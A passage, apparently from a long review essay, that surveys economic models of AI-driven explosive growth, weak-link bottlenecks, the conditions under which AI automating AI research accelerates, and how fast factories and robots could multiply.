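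Chips do not last long, and if wear cut the value of capital by 30% a year, growth in this example would be zero. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that investing 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30%. Their cost figure seems to be wrong, because the $15,000 pays for one year of computing, while the equation requires the price of a machine worker that lasts several years. Three years of computing would cost $45,000, which would cut growth before wear from 30% to 14%. But they estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so correcting the figure would delay their result by only about four years.

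The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that factories can supply chips as fast as buyers want them. It also leaves out new ideas. If machine researchers keep improving technology, *a* rises, and so does the growth rate.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson based his case for explosive growth (above 30% a year) on the loop in the last row of the table, in which more ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems generate more ideas. He said that even models designed to explain the steady growth of the last century usually produce explosive growth once capital can substitute well enough for labour. He also argued, without relying on any model, that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise in the growth rate.

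Davidson also found that most published projections of output to 2100 could not have shown an acceleration. Their authors typically assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate and took population from United Nations forecasts. Because these projections assume steady growth, they are not evidence against explosive growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave it a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

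Erdil and Besiroglu describe three possible drivers of explosive growth. First, new ideas raise output, and higher output leads to more new ideas. Second, the number of digital workers could grow fast enough to cause explosive growth even if technology stood still. Third, output could make a single large jump as machines take over most tasks, which would bring very high growth during that transition. They then estimate the chance that each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth.

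| Objection | How it could prevent explosive growth | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | 10–33% |
| Scarce inputs | Land, energy or equipment cannot increase fast enough | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | The hardest tasks take decades longer than the easiest | 10–33% |
| Unreliable AI | Firms keep people in charge of important decisions | 10–33% |
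| Measurement | Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Harder research | Ideas become harder to find than estimates suggest | 1–10% |
| Taste for human work | People insist on human teachers or performers | 1–10% |
| Precedent | Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | The laws of physics cap output | 1–10% |

They argue that electricity is a weak precedent because it never turned labour into something people could accumulate. On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. They take the possibility of slow automation more seriously. The largest proposed gap they found between the computing power at which AI starts to affect the economy and the amount needed for full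 automation was a factor of about ten billion. They think developers would need at most 30 to 40 years to cross it.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all human work, and that a figure below 20% would be unreasonably low. The table supports this less than it seems to. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 57% using the lowest estimate for each, but only 9% using the highest. They reply that the objections succeed or fail together. For instance, if intelligence turns out to be very good at getting round obstacles, several of the objections would probably fail. That is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend heavily on a general judgement about what intelligence can do.

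### Weak links

The main economic objection to explosive growth is that production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is below 1, every task is essential. With an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that tasks with 90% of the weight in production can expand to x times their old level while the rest stay as they were. Total output becomes

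1/(0.9/x + 0.1)

times its old level. If x is 10, output rises 5.3-fold, and if x is 100, it rises 9.2-fold. Unlimited output of the automated tasks raises the total only tenfold. The formula is Amdahl's law again, applied to output instead of speed.

This assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks stop working. If they all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, and output can rise 100-fold. The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity.

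| Elasticity between tasks | Largest gain if displaced workers stop working | Largest gain if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,150-fold |

Nobody has measured this elasticity well for the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of American data that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Both may be right, because firms that can hand a task to a machine when wages rise can replace labour more easily than the elasticity between tasks would suggest. The capital-labour figures may therefore understate how serious weak links are.

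In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, a century of automation could leave growth unchanged. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, sketched the model in a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Suppose that people or machines must complete a long list of tasks to produce enough invention for 2% growth, and that each task takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the workers they displace can help with the others. Each remaining task then has 1% more workers, exactly enough to offset the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive in this model only if machines take over tasks much faster, or take over all of them.

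### A ceiling and the time taken to reach it

Even if output could rise only tenfold, growth could be explosive for a time, depending on how quickly the gain arrived. A tenfold gain over 20 years is growth of 12% a year, while the same gain over five years is 58% a year. For average growth to pass 30% a year, a tenfold gain would have to arrive within about nine years, or a 100-fold gain within about 18. Growth would fall back once output reached the ceiling, but an economy ten times its old size would still have changed enormously.

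The gain also comes late. If the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers stop working, unlimited output from the first half of all tasks only doubles total output. Going from 80% of tasks to 90% also doubles it, as does going from 90% to 95%. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks a year, output would grow by an average of 1.4% a year over the first fifty years and by about 7% a year in the ninth decade. We should therefore expect weak links to keep the effects modest for decades, even if machines eventually do everything.

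In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will take a long time to accelerate, because machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the software of the financial system.

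### Two attempts to simulate the transition

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines many of these mechanisms in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Users choose the assumptions, and the model calculates a path for the economy. The first part turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second part uses effective compute to set the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each. The third part calculates economic output and how much of it is reinvested in AI.

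Users can pick between two extremes for displaced workers, as in the table of elasticities above. Either everyone moves smoothly to the remaining tasks, or nobody whose task has gone ever works again. They can also include a fixed input, such as land. Building quickly costs extra, according to the formula

cost = I + bI²/(2K),

where I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and b is a number of years. If b is two years, expanding capital by 30% in one year costs 30% more than the equipment itself.

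Two of GATE's assumptions push its growth estimates in opposite directions. The first is that an imaginary planner decides all investment so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner knows exactly how much computing power each step of automation needs, and counts research benefits that firms in a real market could not capture. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the modelled growth far too fast, and offers optional settings for uncertainty and underinvestment. The second assumption, which slows growth, is that technology outside AI never improves. AI in the model can do more and more of the world's work but cannot discover a better drug or battery, so the feedback loop between ideas and output is missing, except in research on chips and AI software. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks.

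Jones and Tonetti began with history instead. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". By this count, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if the share had stayed at its 1950 level. The gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

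Their simulations extend this process into the future, with automation also speeding up research. In the version they describe as a continuation of history, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060.

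In the slow version, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the share of tasks left to people. Either people keep 3% of tasks permanently, or their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by some date. All three fit the same history, and their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Eventually, growth falls to a low rate in the first case and explodes in the last. So even with a perfect record of past growth, we could not tell which long-run future to expect.

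In the middle case, a number called Φ shows how close the economy is to explosive growth. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The model's slow version has a Φ of 0.95, which with population growth of 1% implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, though the economy would take so long to get there that today's children would hardly notice. This long-run result is sensitive to small errors, because in the approximate formula Φ reaches 1 if machines take over tasks at 1.75% a year instead of 1.7%. The forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive, because growth changes slowly when Φ is just above or just below 1.

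Jones's paper is a draft marked "the numbers may change". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the paper's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows and so raise growth to at least 30% by then. The simulations are open to this criticism because they keep investment at 20% of output and research at a constant share, however profitable automation becomes, whereas GATE's planner would invest more. But the fastest scenario already assumes a break with the present, since its growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the paper's starting rate for the actual economy.

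### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a break in American data. He divides inputs into information capital, which improves very quickly, and everything else. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. In his model, whether this can transform the economy depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, production shifts towards computers and growth rises without limit, but if it is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering.

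The acceleration can take a long time even when the elasticity is high enough to produce it. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital, because the economy became so large that workers' tiny share was still a large amount.

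He first checked what consumers buy. If people spent a growing share of their income on goods that were getting cheaper, fast-improving industries would pull up overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share spent on such goods fell slightly more often than it rose, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production, treating growth of 20% a year as the singularity.

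| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about a century away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured productivity gains showing up in other industries | No |

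The two dates come from extending recent trends. The share of income going to capital had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth took off at that level. He concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity*, the version of his paper published in 2021 had seven tests, and the two that passed both put the singularity more than a century away.

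These results are good evidence that information technology up to about 2015 was not replacing labour on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about later machines. Nordhaus saw no reason why the elasticity should stay constant, and he explained why a machine that does the whole job is different. Cutting an airliner's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but with pilotless drones the number of flights no longer depends on the number of pilots. Similarly, in the task models, growth can explode even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, provided machines learn to do every task.

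### What divides the economists

In a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu accepted much the same theory but reached very different forecasts. They debated whether explosive growth would follow the arrival of AI that could do most or all human work, and defined it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

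Besiroglu and Clancy disagree most about how long machines would take to get from the easy tasks to the last ones. Besiroglu expects a few decades at most, because computing power grows with investment, and more of it lets one system take over many tasks at once. He thinks economic growth stays ordinary only if at least a quarter of tasks resist automation or the whole process takes about a century. Clancy answers that the computing power used to train AI systems had already risen about 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on growth. This is a fair objection to expecting growth to follow computing power smoothly. But weak links would also produce a long period with little effect, so the lack of a visible effect so far is not much evidence about the final stage.

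Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, apprentices learn on the job only as fast as work comes in, licences limit who may practise medicine, and advertisers might use AI mainly to cancel out one another's efforts. He doubts any one of these could prevent explosive growth, but thinks they could together. Industries without such obstacles might improve explosively, but their products would become very cheap, so those industries would shrink as a share of the economy. Besiroglu thinks the profits from removing a bottleneck would rise until somebody removed it. He also suggests running slow experiments in parallel, such as launching dozens of rocket designs at nearly the same time.

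Clancy and Besiroglu also disagree about what the history of automation shows. Machines have been replacing dockworkers, assembly workers and human computers for generations, and the incentive to automate has risen with wages, yet economic growth per person has stayed near 2% a year. Clancy infers that models in which automation sets off a boom leave something out. Besiroglu argues that earlier machines each did a narrow job and required expensive changes around them, while one AI system could do many jobs with less reorganisation. Clancy's inference is the better one if AI turns out to need as much reorganisation as electric motors did.

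Economists cannot settle these disagreements with mathematics. They can show that growth accelerates when r + d is greater than 1, or that an elasticity of 0.5 allows a tenfold gain from automating 90% of tasks, but they have to assume whether and when machines will learn the remaining 10%. Clancy also doubts that these models can support strong numerical forecasts so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. He trusts them to show that advanced AI would raise growth, but not by how much. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu said that anything from 25% to 75% would be a reasonable probability of explosive growth after such AI arrives.

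Clancy proposed meeting again once output per person has tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%.

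## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could be the first work in which machines speed up their own improvement. A better AI system can help find better algorithms, the methods engineers use to train and run such systems. Better algorithms get a more capable system out of the same chips, and that system can start on the next round almost immediately. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction to arrive, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (R&D is research and development.)

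Most models of this loop therefore hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed to test whether progress would keep speeding up. If it would, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

### Why full automation is not enough

Having machines do all AI research would not guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers. The outcome then depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 0.8, doubling research effort lets the chips run only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as many researchers. That is less than another doubling, so progress slows down. If r is 1.2, the chips can run 2.3 times as many, and progress speeds up.

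Estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. If all AI research had the same returns as computer chess, it would slow down even after machines took over every task.

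Chan and his co-authors, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for returns. They calculate that if returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result is sensitive to both r and the starting pace. If extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, the standard equation gives

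time for the pace to rise tenfold = (0.9/g) × r/(r − 1),

where g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at the moment of full automation (ln 3 if efficiency triples every year).

| Returns to research | Algorithms start by improving 3-fold a year | Algorithms start by improving 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 12.5 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

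1.5 years is a reasonable figure for high returns or a fast start. If returns are just above 1, progress in the model still accelerates without limit, but people would have about a decade to notice the acceleration.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Full automation is also not necessary for acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group made up mostly of economists, derive a more general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow a small improvement once round the loop and ask whether it comes back larger. Progress accelerates by itself if

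returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1,

or in symbols

r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1.

Here R is research effort, C is AI capability and A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Each ε is an elasticity, so ε_RC measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments.

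Because the three quantities multiply, the loop is weak if any of them is close to zero. Brilliant AI researchers would not speed up progress for long if there were little left to discover, or if their discoveries hardly improved the next model. Full automation mostly concerns ε_RC, so it cannot guarantee on its own that the product exceeds 1.

### Where 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), setting C equal to e raised to the ECI score. Across existing models, tenfold more computing power goes with about 15 more ECI points, which makes the elasticity of capability to computing power about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms act just like more computing power, so ε_CA is also about 6.5.

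They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while staff and experimental computing power also grew about threefold, so r is 1. The condition becomes 1 × ε_RC × 6.5 > 1, so ε_RC has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

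To see whether AI is already that useful, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. Early studies did not clearly show any productivity gain from AI, so they take the starting gain to be zero. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

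The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and faster engineering does not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing power. The two halves of the calculation also use different models. The fourfold estimate comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

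But the average could hide a rising gain per point. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% in total, the last eight would have had to raise it by about 16% each, roughly the threshold, to reach fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Another method they outline suggests the threshold is further away. Older data imply that improving a model by one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. To get ε_RC, we multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, but no company publishes that share. Even at the top of the range, the share would have to be more than half for ε_RC to reach 0.15. At the bottom, even the whole budget would barely be enough.

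The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates by Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill, Hans Gundlach and their co-authors. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw data, and others cover every stage. The last column gives the threshold for each estimate, assuming that research effort grows threefold a year.

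| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small pretraining runs | 1.5-fold | Over 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest pretraining runs | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Ho, all stages | 10-fold | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, a 9% response would be enough. I don't put much weight on that result, because if algorithms have recently improved that fast, research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. But it shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

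A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and the elasticities stay constant, algorithmic progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times, the pace it would have without feedback. Sustaining that pace would require the outside growth to continue.

### What can stop the loop

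The elasticities can fall as AI improves, most obviously because computing power for experiments runs short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 R&D computing power for final training runs and the rest for experimental work. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer experiments as they get bigger. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some full-scale results from very small trials, but nobody knows how widely this will work.

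The computing power for training could run short too. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been greater in large training runs than in small ones. An extreme version of this is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training computing power. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until more chips arrive. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because their companies kept building bigger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

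Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has some of this advantage, and much more of it than biology, because an AI system can change a training program and see within hours whether it runs faster.

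Steps that only people can do limit the loop, just as weak links limit an economy. OpenAI points out that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Epoch AI has started to list these tasks by rating more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate them. People might remain essential for judging which ideas are worth trying, an ability researchers call taste.

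AI systems may also run out of easy discoveries. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where their gains levelled off means little.

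Finally, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and even an unlimited improvement to that process would only double overall efficiency. Gains are also limited when a method is already close to its ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining part. A spurt could meet their condition while it lasted, so meeting it once does not mean that acceleration will continue.

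### When a million researchers get in each other's way

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

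He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI experiments involve similar chains of steps, which extra chips cannot shorten.

A million researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. An example is software that divides a project among AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it all at once.

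If parallelization technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising. Trammell thinks an explosion will probably follow automation, but he gives no date, because hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves.

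Machine researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell's argument weakens every forecast based on past values of r, including Chan and colleagues' forecast of 1.5 years. Those values come from a period when AI companies had too few researchers and their staff doubled or tripled each year, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

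### More copies or better ones

Tadepalli objects to a different assumption in the standard models, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

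In his model, acceleration continues only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Each has its own returns, and both returns must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster while people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of machine work does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its yearly logarithmic growth, about 0.92 (2.5-fold), by that of research staff, 0.86 (2.4-fold). For capability, he starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of this growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These estimates give returns of 3.45 for capability, so efficiency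 is more likely to be the obstacle.

Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, and both requirements held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

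His estimate of capability assumes that 96 timed test tasks are a fair sample of AI research and that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. Including it would make acceleration harder, so 49% is probably too high even as a share of simulations.

Tadepalli's returns of 1.07 and Cunningham's loop strength of 0.56 are compatible, because a loop that is too weak today could be strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much recent models have helped researchers who still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if current trends continued until people did almost none of the work.

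### How long one turn of the loop takes

Under either of those conditions, the speed of progress would still depend heavily on the generation time, which varies widely between parts of AI development, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It could take decades to replace the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months to improve a pretraining run, and seconds to improve the software that surrounds a finished model. The shortest loops will probably run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

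The paper outlines a likely sequence. At first, human research drives steady exponential growth. AI then shortens the generation time, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches a minimum, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it approaches a ceiling. The paper gives no dates, but we can calculate how fast capability would grow at the minimum. If the minimum is three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, and each generation doubles AI capability, then capability rises 16-fold a year. If the minimum is one month, it rises about 4,000-fold a year.

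A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress at a finite date. In Tadepalli's model, such progress is the same thing as self-sustaining acceleration because improvements feed back instantly. The paper adds that growth rates over a limited period cannot show whether progress will become infinite at a finite date. A measure of AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without ever becoming infinite.

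Burtsev (2026) also includes a delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, and assumes that research gets much harder as AI approaches a fixed limit. He defines a reproduction number

R_AI = χ × a/σ,

which works like k in Fermi's pile. Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1. However much effort goes into research, an improvement can multiply by at most R_AI in each cycle. With R_AI at 2 and a delay of half a year, it could at most double every half-year.

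Burtsev then varies only *a*, keeping the delay at half a year, and compares how long AI would take to reach broad human-level ability and, after that, ability far above it.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to far-above-human AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and Burtsev says nobody has measured the quantities behind them. He assumes that human-level AI is halfway to the limit and far-above-human AI is 80% of the way there. Moving the second mark to 70% would cut the 72 years without feedback to 32. The more useful finding is that feedback affects the later stage much more than the earlier one. Even with a at 0.5, which keeps R_AI below 1 throughout, feedback makes far-above-human AI arrive 22 years sooner.

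In Burtsev's model, acceleration always ends because he assumes a fixed limit, though he notes that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration can continue forever because he assumes constant elasticities. Neither model is evidence about whether acceleration will actually end.

He also finds that several laboratories can have a combined reproduction number above 1 even if each laboratory's own number is below 1, provided that discoveries spread between them. In his example, an open network gets from human-level to far-above-human AI in 2.8 years with 20% less research effort than laboratories that share little, which take 6.1 years. This supports the idea that leaks between competitors could speed up the whole field. It also means that measuring the loop inside one company could miss an acceleration across the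 industry.

### Gains that the economy would not feel

An acceleration in AI research could stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help with work in the rest of the economy. AI can keep speeding up AI research even if only the narrow capabilities improve. Progress would probably be fastest in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and parts of chemistry. An AI system could become very good at making training runs cheaper without getting much better at running a hospital or winning a customer's trust.

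Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them at close to the old rate. That rate could fall if, for example, AI already had enough data to beat people at optimising programs but not enough to learn most practical jobs. Nobody has measured how much progress on narrow tasks carries over to broad capabilities, but it could be a lot. A narrow system searching for a better benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost any job.

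AI can also speed up AI research by earning revenue that companies spend on more chips and data. In the fuller version of Cunningham's model, the strengths of these revenue loops and the software loop add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the revenue loops must contribute at least 0.44 for acceleration to sustain itself. The revenue loops are slower than the software loop because chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build.

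## How fast factories, power and computers can multiply

Chips, data centres and power stations depend on factories, and so does most of the equipment inside those factories. Even if machines could do all the labour and design, production could grow only as fast as this equipment could make more equipment.

### One industry's weeks and an economy's months

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests what could cause the very fast growth he had forecast from his growth modes. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers grows much more slowly, and extra machines add little without them. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, output would rise in proportion to capital, and the economy could double every month or so.

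The post cites no data for the figure of a few weeks to a few months and does not explain how Hanson measured it. Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it requires.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses national accounts for a rough test of how fast factories can multiply. It compares the capital of American manufacturers with the value they add to the materials they buy. In 2022 they held about $5.4 trillion of capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, which must be a slip.) At that pace, they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

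*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, shows where a figure of weeks could come from. Binder used official tables of what each American industry buys from every other. He assumed that robots do all the work around the clock, and calculated how long each industry would take to make enough of its own product to expand. Machine-tool makers would take 29 days, steelworks 18 days and the computing industry 10 days. But a steelworks also needs buildings, furnaces and electricity to expand, and the industries that supply those need steel and one another's products. The economy as a whole would take about seven months to double, even without construction delays. Hanson's figure is therefore plausible for a single industry's own product, but much too fast for an economy using present methods.

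### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people who lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these one-time gains would raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

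A self-described rough research note estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of its two methods starts from the two years manufacturers need to reproduce their capital. Better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, but the time needed to build complex factories would lengthen it.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average worker, would do work worth six times that, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the estimate because new factories are expensive and take time to build, and shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust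 this method less, with good reason. It values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful. The appendix also ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

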